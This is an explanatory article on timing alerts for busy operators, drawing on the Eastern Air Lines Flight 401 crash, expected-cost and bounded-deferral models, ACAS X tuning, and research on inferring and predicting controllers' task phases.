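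Equipment faults and other abnormal situations were a factor in 19 incidents. Crews rarely get to practise handling these, and urgency narrows their attention further. Dismukes and colleagues suggest that one of the biggest hazards of a fault is that it distracts the crew from everything else. An alert about a minor fault can therefore do harm long after it stops sounding.

Monitoring is also easy to abandon without noticing, because a pilot who stops watching the altimeter has no half-finished step as a reminder. A pilot who leaves a checklist can keep a thumb on the last item, as many do, which provides the kind of cue needed to resume a task under the memory-for-goals model.

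The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is the classic case. On the night of 29 December 1972, the Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked in place did not come on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and switched on the autopilot. The first officer took out the light fitting and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the flight engineer below to look at the wheel.

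The captain may have nudged the control column as he turned to speak to the engineer, which would have switched off the part of the autopilot that holds altitude. The pilots later reduced power, probably on purpose and while looking only at their speed, and the aircraft began to descend. At 1,750 feet a chime sounded for half a second because the aircraft was 250 feet below its chosen altitude, but nobody mentioned it. Ninety-four seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades, and 101 people died, two of them after more than a week. The nose wheel had been down and locked all along, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

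On this type of aircraft, an amber light could flash for as long as the altitude was wrong, but Eastern's version kept the light off below 2,500 feet. The chime was the only altitude alert the crew got until the last two seconds, when another warning began to sound. In its *Safety Recommendations A-73-11 thru 13* (1973), the NTSB asked for the light to also work at lower altitudes.

### Interruptions that rescue

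About half a minute before Flight 401 crashed, the approach controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display. The equipment sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps, so the controller wasn't alarmed and asked only how things were "comin' along out there". The crew answered within four seconds and asked to turn back to the airport. The call got their attention but gave them no reason to look at the altimeter. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a review of the accident, concludes that a properly worded call could have stopped the descent and perhaps prevented the crash.

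The incident reports contain many successful rescues, although Damos and Tabachnick didn't set out to study them. In 148 cases, they could tell both how many pilots had been interrupted and who or what first detected the effect of the interruption. The crew detected it first in 82 cases, and air traffic control or an automatic system did in the other 66, often by interrupting the crew again. One crew had set their altimeter wrongly and avoided a possible crash into the ground only because a controller warned them that they were too low. When a single pilot had been interrupted, that pilot noticed the effect only 40% of the time.

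These figures can't show how often interruptions help crews, for the same reason they can't show how often interruptions cause harm. A timely call that prevents an incident leaves no report. But the figures are enough to rule out the number of interruptions as a measure of safety, because leaving the crew of Flight 401 undisturbed would not have prevented the crash.

They also expose a weakness in any system that holds alerts back when the operator is busy. The Eastern crew were talking, handling equipment and working on a fault. Software that estimated interruption cost from those signs would probably have rated it very high, and might have held the altitude alert for a quieter moment. The true interruption cost was low, because the crew were changing a light bulb. To avoid this error, a system must estimate how much the current task matters and what the operator is neglecting, as well as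 how busy they are.

This evidence does not mean that alerts should always interrupt immediately. If one pilot is already correcting the altitude, a second chime is a nuisance alert. The Eastern chime sounded immediately but did no good. An alert meant to break someone's concentration on the wrong problem probably has to indicate what is wrong and continue until they respond.

Airlines responded to the crash mainly by changing how crews divide the work. The crash helped to bring about crew resource management, the teamwork training now standard for airline pilots. One of its basic rules is that one pilot always flies the aircraft while others deal with the fault. An altitude alert then reaches a pilot who is already assigned to watch the altitude, so it disrupts their work very little. This division is hard to maintain in practice. In Damos and Tabachnick's reports from two-pilot crews, more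 than half of the calls from air traffic control interrupted both pilots.

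## Calculating whether to alert now or wait

The crew of Flight 401 needed an interruption, while a pilot halfway through a checklist is usually better left alone for a few seconds. Software can treat these cases differently only if it can compare the harm of interrupting with the harm of waiting. The usual method is to estimate the expected harm of each option and choose the option with the lower estimate. Good numbers for this simple calculation are hard to find.

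### The expected-cost rule

Horvitz and colleagues set out the basic rule in their 1999 article. Software can't determine for certain what a person is doing, so it averages the interruption cost over the possibilities, weighted by probability. Suppose the assistant program estimates an 80% chance that the controller is listening to a readback, with an interruption cost of 35 units, and a 20% chance that they are talking to a colleague, with an interruption cost of 10. The expected interruption cost is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30 units.

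The program averages over uncertainty about the message in the same way. If there is a 90% chance that the second conflict is real and each second of delay adds 2 units of loss, and a 10% chance that it is a false alarm and delay adds no loss, the expected loss is 1.8 units per second of delay.

An alert saves only the delay that would have happened without it, so the program also needs to estimate when the controller would have noticed the conflict unprompted. The rule is then to alert when this net value is above zero:

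net value = r × L − c

where r is the expected loss per second, L is the expected number of seconds until the operator would find out anyway, and c is the expected interruption cost. If the controller would otherwise look at that part of the screen in 20 seconds, silence costs 36 units and the alert is worth giving. If they would look in 10 seconds, silence costs 18 and the program should stay quiet.

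L is easy to get wrong. Pilots normally check the altimeter often, so an estimate based on normal habits would have been that the Eastern crew would notice their descent within a few seconds, but they did not notice it in time.

The same calculation can help to choose the type of alert. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes an office system that compared every available device and signal, allowing for the chance that the message would not get through. In the controller's case, a spoken alert that they are certain to notice has a net value of 36 − 30 = 6. A colour change with an interruption cost of 3 and a 50% chance of being noticed has a net value of 18 − 3 = 15, so the rule favours the colour change. That might be fine for email, but in a control room it means that half the time the controller doesn't know about the conflict,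 and a designer who looked only at the averages could miss this.

### Putting a limit on the wait

A program can recalculate the net value every second and hold the alert until the value becomes positive, but a busy operator might then never get it. Bounded deferral guarantees delivery by limiting the wait. In the 2003 version, each message has its own deadline, and the device looks for a good moment to deliver it before then. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to choose the maximum wait.

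In this model, the operator is either busy or free. Interrupting a busy operator costs c, and interrupting a free one costs nothing. Let d(t) be the cost of learning about the condition t seconds late, P(t) the probability that the operator has become free by time t, and p(t) the corresponding density, roughly the chance that the operator becomes free in the second around t.

If the operator becomes free at some time s before the limit, the system alerts them then and the only cost is d(s). If they are still busy at the limit t, the system interrupts them and the cost is c + d(t). Averaging over both cases gives the expected cost of a limit t:

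W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ p(s) d(s) ds + (1 − P(t)) × (c + d(t))

To find the best limit, differentiate this. Two terms cancel, leaving

W′(t) = (1 − P(t)) × d′(t) − c × p(t)

which is zero when

d′(t) = c × p(t) / (1 − P(t))

The left side is the harm from one more second of delay. The fraction on the right is the chance that an operator who is still busy will become free in the next second. Multiplying this fraction by c gives the interruption cost the system can expect to avoid by waiting that second. The system should therefore wait while this expected saving exceeds the harm from delay, and alert when the two become equal.

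This condition finds the best limit only if the cost of an extra second goes from below the saving to above it at that point. (Achlioptas and Horvitz print the wrong sign for this test in their general derivation, but the right one in the special case that follows.) A designer also has to compare the result with the two extremes, alerting at once and waiting until the operator is free, however long that takes.

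### The controller's sixty seconds

The readback will end in a few seconds, but the controller may go straight on to another call. Suppose they take 20 seconds on average to become free, with the same chance of becoming free in every second (an exponential distribution). Let c be 30 and let d(t) be 0.03t², so d is 3 for a delay of 10 seconds and 48 for a delay of 40 seconds.

A busy controller has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming free in any given second, so each second of waiting saves 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 units on average. After t seconds, one more second of delay adds 0.06t units of harm. The two are equal at 25 seconds, so that is the best limit on the wait.

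| Maximum wait | Chance of interrupting a busy controller | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (alert at once) | 100% | 30.0 |
| 5 seconds | 78% | 24.0 |
| 15 seconds | 47% | 18.3 |
| 25 seconds | 29% | 17.1 |
| 35 seconds | 17% | 17.7 |
| No limit | 0% | 24.0 |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first 15 seconds, so a cautious designer can shorten the limit from 25 seconds to 15 and add only about one unit to the expected cost.

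The decision depends heavily on how the lengths of busy spells are distributed. If the distribution is exponential, knowing how long the controller has been busy doesn't help predict how much longer they will be. The length of a readback is much more predictable. If the program could be sure that the controller would be free in four seconds, waiting would lose about half a unit, compared with 30 for alerting at once. Recognising the task phase therefore helps far more here than fine-tuning the limit. For some other busy spells, the longer they have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue, so the system should give up waiting sooner.

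### The latest safe alert time

The cost 0.03t² rises smoothly, but a real conflict has a point after which it is too late to act. The latest safe alert time is the time available minus the time the operator needs to notice the alert, understand it and act. Suppose the controller needs up to five seconds to notice the alert and another 20 to look, decide and speak. With 60 seconds available, the alert must come by 60 − 25 = 35 seconds. The best limit of 25 seconds is earlier than this deadline, so it does not need to change.

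If the second conflict leaves only 40 seconds, the system must alert by 15 seconds, and the expected cost rises from about 17 to about 18. If it leaves 25 seconds or less, the system should alert immediately. In general, the system should use the best limit from the formula or the latest safe alert time, whichever comes first.

An alert that has missed its latest safe time may still be useful. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) illustrates this with a simplified model of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today. The model at first assumes that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so it gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision. Some real pilots would respond faster, and when the model allows for this, later alerts become worthwhile. Treating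 the average response time as a fixed cut-off would therefore silence alerts that could still prevent an accident.

### How long office workers stay busy

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) measured how quickly their colleagues at Microsoft became free. They first reanalysed five hours of video of each of two office workers, who had marked when an interruption would have been most disruptive. These periods lasted an average of 21 seconds for one worker, a program manager, and 202 seconds for the other, a software developer.

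They then collected 4,803 busy spells from 113 people over three working days. Each person set their own rules for what counted as busy, such as having a certain program open or a conversation going on nearby. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes.

Finally, they compared a week of two people's email with logs of when each person was busy. If every email had triggered an alert, waiting up to four minutes would have cut the alerts that arrived at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. For the second person, a wait of just over a minute would have been enough for all the urgent messages.

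These results make bounded deferral look very attractive for email, but the researchers calculated them from past records. Nobody received a delayed alert, and the study didn't measure whether people worked better or missed anything important.

The waits may also be longer than they first appear, because messages are more likely to arrive during long busy spells than short ones. Horvitz and co-workers treat the length of a spell as an upper limit on a message's wait, since most messages arrive partway through one. That is true of any single message, but the average wait here would be longer than the average spell. The spells varied so much, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, that a message arriving at a random busy moment would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is nearly all of the controller's minute.

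A more important difference is that in air traffic control, alerts are linked to workload. Email arrives whether or not an office worker is concentrating, so the model can treat the message and the busy spell as unrelated. Conflicts between aircraft are more common in heavy traffic, when the controller is also busiest. An assistant that learned how long busy spells typically last from a whole shift would therefore expect the controller to be free sooner than they will be in the conditions that produce most alerts.

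### Expected cost in the cockpit

ACAS X, which helps pilots avoid midair collisions, is the best example of an expected-cost system in safety-critical work. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it is now an accepted international standard. Once a second, it estimates where both aircraft are and how they are moving, then looks up the expected cost of each instruction it could give the pilots and of giving none. It chooses the option with the lowest cost.

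Engineers calculate these costs in advance by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to giving, strengthening or reversing an alert. At each earlier moment, the total cost of an action is its own cost plus the average cost of the situations it could lead to. This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for the option of acting later.

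The resulting system sometimes waits before alerting, because when the other aircraft is at nearly the same height, it can be better to hold the alert briefly until it is clear which aircraft will end up above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS does not delay alerts in this way. Waiting avoids some unnecessary alerts and some instructions that the system would later have to reverse. The bounded deferral formula leaves out this benefit because it treats the alert as equally accurate whenever the operator gets it. An assistant that waited five seconds might likewise detect that the second conflict was about to resolve itself.

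ACAS X is not evidence that waiting for a busy operator is safe. It decides whether to tell pilots to climb or descend using the aircraft's relative height and vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time left. None of these describes what the pilots are doing, so it penalizes an alert in the middle of a checklist as much as one in quiet cruise. This is reasonable for a system that mostly acts in the last minute before a possible collision, when little else the pilots are doing could matter more.

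### Costs that someone has to invent

The cost units in the controller example are invented, but doubling every cost would leave the best limit unchanged. The limit depends on the size of the interruption cost relative to the delay cost. Setting c to 30 means that interrupting the readback does as much harm as telling the controller about the conflict 32 seconds late. If a controller thought the interruption did only as much harm as a 14-second delay, c would be about 6, and the best limit would fall from 25 seconds to 5.

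Five seconds seems more realistic, because under the FAA's categories the controller should hear about the second conflict immediately. If the formula gives a wait of 25 seconds, the numbers in it are probably wrong.

Microsoft's researchers asked people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption, and let users adjust the costs with sliders. Office workers can perhaps put a price on an interruption from email, but it is hard to see how a controller could price a small chance of missing a wrong readback. More recent designs often leave the costs unspecified. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes a design for personal AI agents, applies the same rule in a window before each deadline but leaves others to set the value of acting and the cost of interrupting.

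*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes a more convincing approach, used to develop ACAS X. In nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months, the team changed the costs, simulated the results and judged them on separate measures of safety, disruption and acceptability to pilots, rather than trying to discover the true cost of an alert. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often. The team then raised the cost of alerting and added a cost for instructions that differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing.

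In simulation, the ninth version had a 59% lower risk of near-collision than TCAS. On recorded encounters, it gave half as many alerts and 28% fewer of the most disruptive kind, though in the paper's abstract the overall reduction in alerts is 59%. Invented costs are much less of a problem if designers adjust them like settings and judge the system by outcomes that people care about.

However, that approach needs a lot of data. The team had over 100,000 recorded encounters and a statistical model of US air traffic that could generate millions more. Research on interruptions has no comparable source of data.

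### When one outcome is a collision

When an outcome is extremely harmful, a change in its probability too small to measure can also determine whether waiting is better. In the controller example, waiting up to 25 seconds has an advantage of about 13 units over alerting at once. If a collision counts as a loss of a million units, that advantage disappears once waiting raises the chance of a collision by 13 in a million. A simulator study with a few dozen controllers could not detect so small a change.

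Waiting can still be the right choice, because a badly timed alert can also cause a collision by making the controller miss a wrong readback. So the million units for a collision belong on both sides of the comparison. The answer then depends mainly on whether a collision is more likely if the system alerts now or if it waits, and the exact number assigned to a collision hardly matters. Both probabilities are tiny, and neither is known.

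A designer can avoid weighing collisions against interruptions by setting a safety limit first and reducing interruptions only within it. The ACAS X team took a similar approach, giving safety priority and requiring the new system to be at least as safe as TCAS. They also separated near-collisions that the system caused from those it failed to prevent. Holland and colleagues note that the ones it caused usually get more attention. For a system that defers alerts, these would be accidents that the operator could have prevented if the alert had come immediately. Designers should probably accept very few of them, even if the system prevents more accidents than it causes, because operators will not trust software that withheld a warning they needed.

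### Uncertain deadlines

If delay is harmless until the latest safe alert time and very harmful afterwards, the formula sets the limit at exactly that time, where a small error in the estimate does the most harm.

The time an operator needs is never exactly known. If the controller's response time averages 25 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, an alert at 35 seconds will be too late half the time. To keep that risk to one in a thousand, the alert has to come within about 20 seconds. The deadline made no difference when the response time was fixed, but it now requires an alert earlier than the best limit of 25 seconds.

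Real response times probably vary more than this, as they did among Latorella's pilots. The time available is also a forecast, since either aircraft may turn or change speed.

People may also respond in a way the software wasn't designed to handle. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction and descended too. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that TCAS's logic at the time did not allow the reversal that would have prevented the collision. ACAS X treats the pilots' response time as random. A system that defers alerts needs at least this much caution, and should calculate how long it can wait by assuming a slow response and the shortest plausible deadline.

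### Several alerts at once

The formula handles one alert at a time. Suppose two conflicts appear together, and each must be resolved within 60 seconds and takes the controller 25 seconds. Considered separately, each alert can wait 35 seconds. But the controller has to deal with the conflicts one after the other, so the first alert must come within 10 seconds. A program that calculated each limit separately would hold both alerts until 35 seconds, leaving enough time to resolve only one conflict.

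Holding alerts also tends to bunch them together. If the program holds four alerts and releases them all when the readback ends, the controller has to deal with all four in what would have been a free moment.

Some bunching of alerts is useful. Horvitz and colleagues suggest combining several messages into one alert and comparing their total value with the cost of a single, more complicated interruption. Messages that don't justify an interruption individually may justify one together. The researchers warn that adding up the values overstates the benefit when the messages cover the same thing, as two alerts about one aircraft might.

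Adding up benefits and risks across conflicts can also be dangerous, because a large benefit in one can hide a serious risk in another. When several aircraft are close, ACAS X avoids this by finding the worst outcome of each possible instruction for any of those aircraft, then choosing the instruction whose worst outcome is least bad. Katz and colleagues give an example in which two aircraft are equally far away, one on each side. Turning either way could be equally bad, and the system recommends no manoeuvre. For AI agents that share one person's attention, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes separate costs for interrupting the person and for the time they spend answering.

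### Thresholds that need retuning

Designers who don't trust the cost estimates may prefer simple rules for each task phase, such as "during a readback, alert only if less than 30 seconds remain". *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind in a simulation. A software agent patrolled a grid and inspected checkpoints while alarms went off elsewhere. Each inspection had two or three phases, with a larger penalty for abandoning the later ones. An alarm expired after 7 to 12 time steps if the agent had not dealt with it.

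| How the agent decided when to respond | Alarms resolved, two phases | Alarms resolved, three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of a phase | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Simple threshold for each phase | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Detailed thresholds and checks | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| Policy learned by trial and error | 62.8% | 62.4% |

The first method amounts to waiting for a breakpoint, however long that takes. It did badly because the last phase took 10 steps, about as long as most alarms lasted.

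A simple threshold can seem sensible and still make the agent respond too late. In the last phase of the two-phase version, the agent responded only when an alarm had six steps or fewer left. But alarms appeared at least five steps away and took two more steps to resolve, so six steps were not enough. This probably explains why the agent incurred a slightly higher interruption cost than the learned policy (63.7 against 61.7 per run) and still resolved far fewer alarms. The threshold seems to have been chosen without considering the latest safe alert time.

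The detailed rules did check whether the agent could reach an alarm in time. When Li and colleagues divided the inspection into three phases instead of two, they also changed these rules' settings. For example, an alarm had to be worth 4.5 times the interruption cost, up from 3.5, before the agent would abandon the last phase. They say that any change in the deadlines, rewards, interruption costs or phase lengths would require redesigning or retuning the rules. In a control room, a new procedure or sector boundary could change several of these at once.

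Learning doesn't remove the problem. The learned policy had 8,000 practice runs in the same simulated world it was tested in, and would need more if that world changed. Real controllers can't work through thousands of practice runs while the software makes mistakes. The simulation also had no human operator. The agent interrupted its own work, at costs the researchers had chosen, so the percentages don't measure how well people would cope with interruptions.

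ACAS X needed retuning for similar reasons. Its designers had not explicitly modelled simultaneous landings on parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS in these encounters, although it gave far fewer overall. The team later calculated a separate cost table for parallel approaches.

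## Working out which phase of the task the operator is in

The example of the expected-cost rule assumed an 80% chance that the controller was listening to a readback. A real system has to infer the task phase and estimate that probability from the radar data, the radio channel and a log of the controller's clicks.

Methods for identifying the operator's task phase range from a few fixed rules to neural networks trained on months of traffic. The simple methods work well when the phase is visible from outside, as when an aircraft accelerates along a runway. There is little evidence so far that the complex ones can detect when a controller is resolving a conflict, the phase that matters most in the example.

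### Fixed thresholds

The simplest method compares a few measurements with fixed limits. For example, if an aircraft is on the runway at high engine power and moving faster than 80 knots, it is taking off. Airliners already use such rules to block certain alerts during takeoff and landing. Engineers can test these rules thoroughly because they use only a few measurements and the same values always give the same answer.

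Near the boundary between two phases, small changes in height or speed can make a system with fixed limits switch back and forth between them. One remedy is fuzzy logic, which lets an aircraft count as partly in one phase and partly in another. *Phased Flight Trajectory Prediction with Deep Learning* (2022) uses it to divide recorded flights into takeoff, en-route and approach, because the tracking data have no phase labels. Many of the recordings came from training aircraft at Florida flight schools. Limits designed for airliners would probably misclassify these flights, since small trainers cruise at heights that airliners only pass through.

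The aircraft's configuration can also be misleading. Flight 401 was flying low near an airport with its wheels down, so a simple rule would probably have classed it as on approach, even though the crew had broken off the landing.

Even when correctly identified, the phase of flight is only a rough guide to what the pilots are doing. In level cruise, one crew may be chatting while another is halfway through reprogramming the flight computer.

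### Following a written procedure

If designers write down the steps of a procedure in advance, software can match each of the operator's actions to the list and work out which step comes next. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, explain that this makes breakpoints easy to detect in tasks with a fairly fixed order, but that they are much harder to detect in free-form tasks such as writing.

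A readback suits this method well because its steps always come in the same order. According to *V2TATC* (2026), software can already turn radio audio into text, then identify who was speaking and where each turn ended. *V2TATC* describes a way to link controllers' spoken instructions to the paths that aircraft fly, using data from the San Francisco Bay Area. Controllers currently have to make that link in their heads. A program that could make it might treat an instruction as unfinished until the aircraft starts to comply, rather than until the pilot stops talking.

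The controller's check is harder to observe, because a controller who is satisfied with a readback may say nothing. The program has to treat a second or two of silence as the end of the check, even though the controller may have been distracted and never checked.

This method also fails when people leave a procedure without saying so. If a pilot abandons a checklist at item six to answer the radio, the program may show item six as the current step for the next ten minutes. A system that held alerts until the end of the checklist would then delay them far too long, unless it had a maximum waiting time.

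### Breakpoints in computer work

Iqbal and Bailey tried to find breakpoints without a list of steps. They recorded six people for at least an hour each while they edited documents, edited images or wrote programs on their own computers. Another 24 people watched the recordings and marked coarse, medium and fine breakpoints. Coarse breakpoints were typically switches to an unrelated activity, such as checking email. A medium breakpoint might be opening another document, and a fine one might be finishing a copy-and-paste.

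The researchers kept the 445 breakpoints that enough observers agreed on, then trained small neural networks to recognise them from events such as saving a file or switching between programs.

| What the model had to identify | Accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse breakpoint or none, in any task | 87.1% | 50% |
| Medium, fine or none, in document editing | 69.4% | 39% |
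| Medium, fine or none, in image editing | 76.3% | 50% |
| Medium, fine or none, in programming | 75.8% | 51% |

This was an encouraging result in 2007, and *Oasis* (2010) later described a framework for timing notifications by breakpoints of these three sizes. But the figures would be much worse in continuous use, because coarse breakpoints are rare. The coarse test contained 69 breakpoints and 70 moments without one, whereas only about 3% of the ten-second slices in the full recordings contained a coarse breakpoint. The model wrongly reported a breakpoint in 11 of those 70 moments. At the same error rate throughout the recordings, it would have found about 62 real coarse breakpoints and reported about 350 false ones. Most notifications held for a coarse breakpoint would then have arrived at a smaller one or in the middle of a step.

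The models also performed less consistently when users marked the breakpoints in their own recordings. Accuracy for medium and fine breakpoints ranged from 86% for one user editing images to 14% for one programmer. Observers see only the screen, so a model trained on their judgements can miss what the user was thinking about.

In this kind of work, the average wait after a fine breakpoint was 114 seconds for the next fine one, 179 seconds for the next medium one and 434 seconds for the next coarse one. Iqbal and Bailey considered such waits practical for non-critical notifications, but even the shortest average is nearly twice the time the controller has to deal with the second conflict.

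A controller's breakpoints come more often but may be short. The gap between two radio calls might last two or three seconds, and a model that processes ten seconds of activity at a time would often detect the gap only after it had ended.

### Updating the probability of a hidden phase

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible phase and updates it with each new piece of evidence, whereas the methods above usually settle on one answer. Horvitz and colleagues designed their office alerting system around a Bayesian network, a map of how variables influence one another, with probabilities attached. The user's appointments, the time of day, approaching deadlines and the program in use affected the probability of each possible focus of attention.

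The adjustment follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the assistant program starts with a 0.7 probability that the controller is monitoring traffic and a 0.3 probability that they are resolving a conflict. The controller then opens a tool that measures the distance between two aircraft. Say that controllers do this in 20% of ten-second periods while monitoring and in 80% while resolving a conflict. The program multiplies each starting probability by the matching percentage:

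monitoring: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

resolving a conflict: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

It then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The probability that the controller is resolving a conflict becomes 0.24 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.63. If the interruption cost is zero during monitoring and 30 units during a conflict, the expected interruption cost rises from 9 to about 19.

A designer might be tempted to simplify this by picking the most likely phase and using its cost.

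| Evidence so far | Chance that the controller is resolving a conflict | Cost according to the most likely phase | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 9 |
| One measurement | 63% | 30 | 19 |
| Two measurements | 87% | 30 | 26 |

Before the first measurement, the shortcut sets the cost at zero, so the system would give an alert worth only 2 units despite a 30% chance of doing 30 units of harm. After the measurement, the shortcut sets the cost at 30, so the system would hold back an alert worth 25 units that the expected-cost rule would give. When the probability is close to 50%, a tiny change in it can switch the cost between zero and 30.

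The phase affects the benefit of an alert as well as its cost. A controller who is monitoring traffic might notice the second conflict unprompted in 5 seconds, while one who is absorbed in the first conflict might take 20. At 1.8 units of loss per second, the alert saves 9 units when the controller is monitoring and 36 when the controller is absorbed. It is worth giving in both phases, even though it costs 30 units when the controller is absorbed. A system that used the phase only to estimate interruption cost would compare the 9 units with an expected cost of 19 and withhold the alert. A system that made the same mistake could have withheld a needed alert from the crew of Flight 401.

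The 87% in the table assumes the second measurement is independent evidence. If the controller measures the same pair of aircraft twice out of habit, the second measurement adds almost no information, and a program that gives it full weight will produce an overconfident estimate.

### When the phase changes or two tasks overlap

Estimates of the phase also go out of date. Suppose that within ten seconds, a controller resolving a conflict has a 20% chance of finishing, and one who is monitoring has a 5% chance of starting on a new conflict. The 63% probability that the controller is resolving a conflict then falls to 52% after ten seconds, before the program uses any new evidence. If the controller also makes no measurement in that time, applying Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 22%.

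That last step may be a serious mistake, because a program that relies on visible actions is likely to confuse hard thinking with free time. The controller may have made no measurement because the conflict is over, or because they are still studying the screen for a solution.

Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2023) encountered a different problem in their research on fighter pilots. In *Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots*, they report that their earlier method for recognising pilots' tasks produced a highly fragmented record, which they attribute to how often the pilots shifted their gaze. Their intended users manage a team of unmanned vehicles from the cockpit of a fast jet. If one of these pilots glances at another display for half a second, the software may register two changes of task.

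The two researchers propose grouping the fragments into longer activities or classifying whole sequences of them. Either should give a steadier picture, but with a delay. A program that requires five seconds of consistent evidence before registering a phase change will filter out most glances, but it will also detect the end of a readback five seconds late, when the controller may already be talking to another aircraft.

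Grouping doesn't fully solve the problem of operators who do two tasks at once. Horvitz and colleagues defined their states of attention as mutually exclusive, so the probabilities had to add up to 100%. If a controller is listening to a readback while working out a conflict, such a model can assign a 50% chance to each task, as if the controller were doing only one of them. If each task alone has an interruption cost of 30, the model puts the cost at 30, although an alert could disrupt both tasks. The program can avoid this by estimating separately whether the operator is doing each task, but it then needs an interruption cost for every combination of tasks.

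### Predicting the controller's next tasks

A system that could predict the controller's next tasks could look ahead for a gap in which to interrupt. CODA, a European project in the SESAR programme, tried to make such predictions so that a digital assistant could share the work with controllers. According to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, the project ran from September 2023 to February 2026 and also worked on predicting controllers' mental states. CODA's *ATCO Tasks prediction model* (2024) reports that the team asked its advisory board in December 2023 whether predicting controllers' tasks was feasible, and got no answer.

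CODA's data came from one high-altitude sector in Spain and included 319 one-hour recordings of controllers' actions from 2023, covering 12,011 flights, along with flight plans and radar tracks. Two thirds of the recorded actions were the first radio contact with an aircraft or its release at the end. The recordings captured only actions that involved the controller's equipment and led to contact with a crew, so they left out general monitoring. A model trained on them therefore can't learn when a controller is monitoring, the activity that interruptions disrupted most often in Damos and Tabachnick's incident reports.

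The first approach tried to predict how many tasks of each type a flight would require in the next ten minutes. It used about 110 pieces of information per flight, such as position, delay and surrounding traffic. The team compared several methods, and the best overall was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

| Task | Accuracy | Share of actual tasks that the LSTM predicted | False predictions |
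|---|---|---|---|
| First radio contact | 92.8% | 79.8% | 3.2% |
| Release of the aircraft | 92.7% | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| Routine change of level | 98.5% | 76.2% | 0.6% |
| Shortcut to a later point on the route | 98.8% | 70.0% | 0.4% |
| Change of level for separation or sequencing | 99.2% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| Change of speed for separation or sequencing | 99.9% | 45.8% | 0.01% |

CODA describes its high accuracy figures as somewhat misleading. In most cases no task occurred, so a program that always predicted "nothing" would also score very highly. The LSTM was 99.9% accurate on speed changes but missed more than half of them. The results may also be too favourable because the ten-minute windows overlapped. If the team split them at random between training and testing, the model may have been tested on almost the same moments it was trained on.

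CODA concluded that none of the models was good enough for a real system, though the LSTM might be with more data. The plan was also to predict when each task would happen, but the task predictions were so poor that this step was dropped and the whole window was used as the predicted time. For a system that holds alerts, the lack of precise timing is a bigger failure than the missed tasks, because knowing that a controller will probably change an aircraft's level at some point in the next ten minutes doesn't help to find a free moment in the next forty seconds.

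The second, less ambitious approach used only a few facts to estimate the probability that each type of task would occur within the next five minutes. For the first radio contact, it used how soon the aircraft would reach the sector and how long it would spend there, since controllers often don't take over an aircraft that crosses only a corner of it. For shortcuts, the starting probability was 11%, but this rose to 48% if the controller had already turned the aircraft off its route to avoid other traffic. A controller can follow this calculation far more easily than that of a neural network with 110 inputs.

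This approach failed completely for separation and sequencing (putting aircraft in order), the group of tasks that includes resolving a conflict. CODA tested several possible signs of these tasks, including a busy sector and two aircraft due to pass close together, but none helped for an individual flight. The result for close passes is surprising because they are the reason for separation tasks. One explanation is that a controller can resolve a conflict by moving just one of the two aircraft, and the data don't show which one they will choose. The recordings also mixed separation tasks with sequencing tasks.

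The second approach is easier to understand, but its predictions remain untested. CODA checked only that the patterns it used were similar in different random parts of the data, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the first approach.

### Counting instructions and allowing for personal habits

Predicting only the number of instructions is easier. Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, did this for a busy sector above London, using 116,614 instructions from the summer of 2019. Their neural network links aircraft that may use the same heights, and predicts how many instructions the aircraft now in the sector will receive in the next ten minutes. Its average error was 1.83 instructions, compared with 3.44 for a simple rule that counted one instruction for each aircraft not yet cleared to its exit level.

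The network was least accurate in the busiest periods. When controllers gave 12 or more instructions, its typical prediction was 2 too low, and two standard machine-learning methods were almost 4 too low. An alerting system that relied on such predictions would overestimate the controller's free time in those periods. Henderson and colleagues present the model as a tool for research and training, not for live operations.

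They also point out that controllers can safely resolve the same traffic with different sets of instructions, so the recorded number is one of several right answers. This limits how accurate any prediction can be. CODA likewise found that controllers' differing strategies made their decisions hard to predict.

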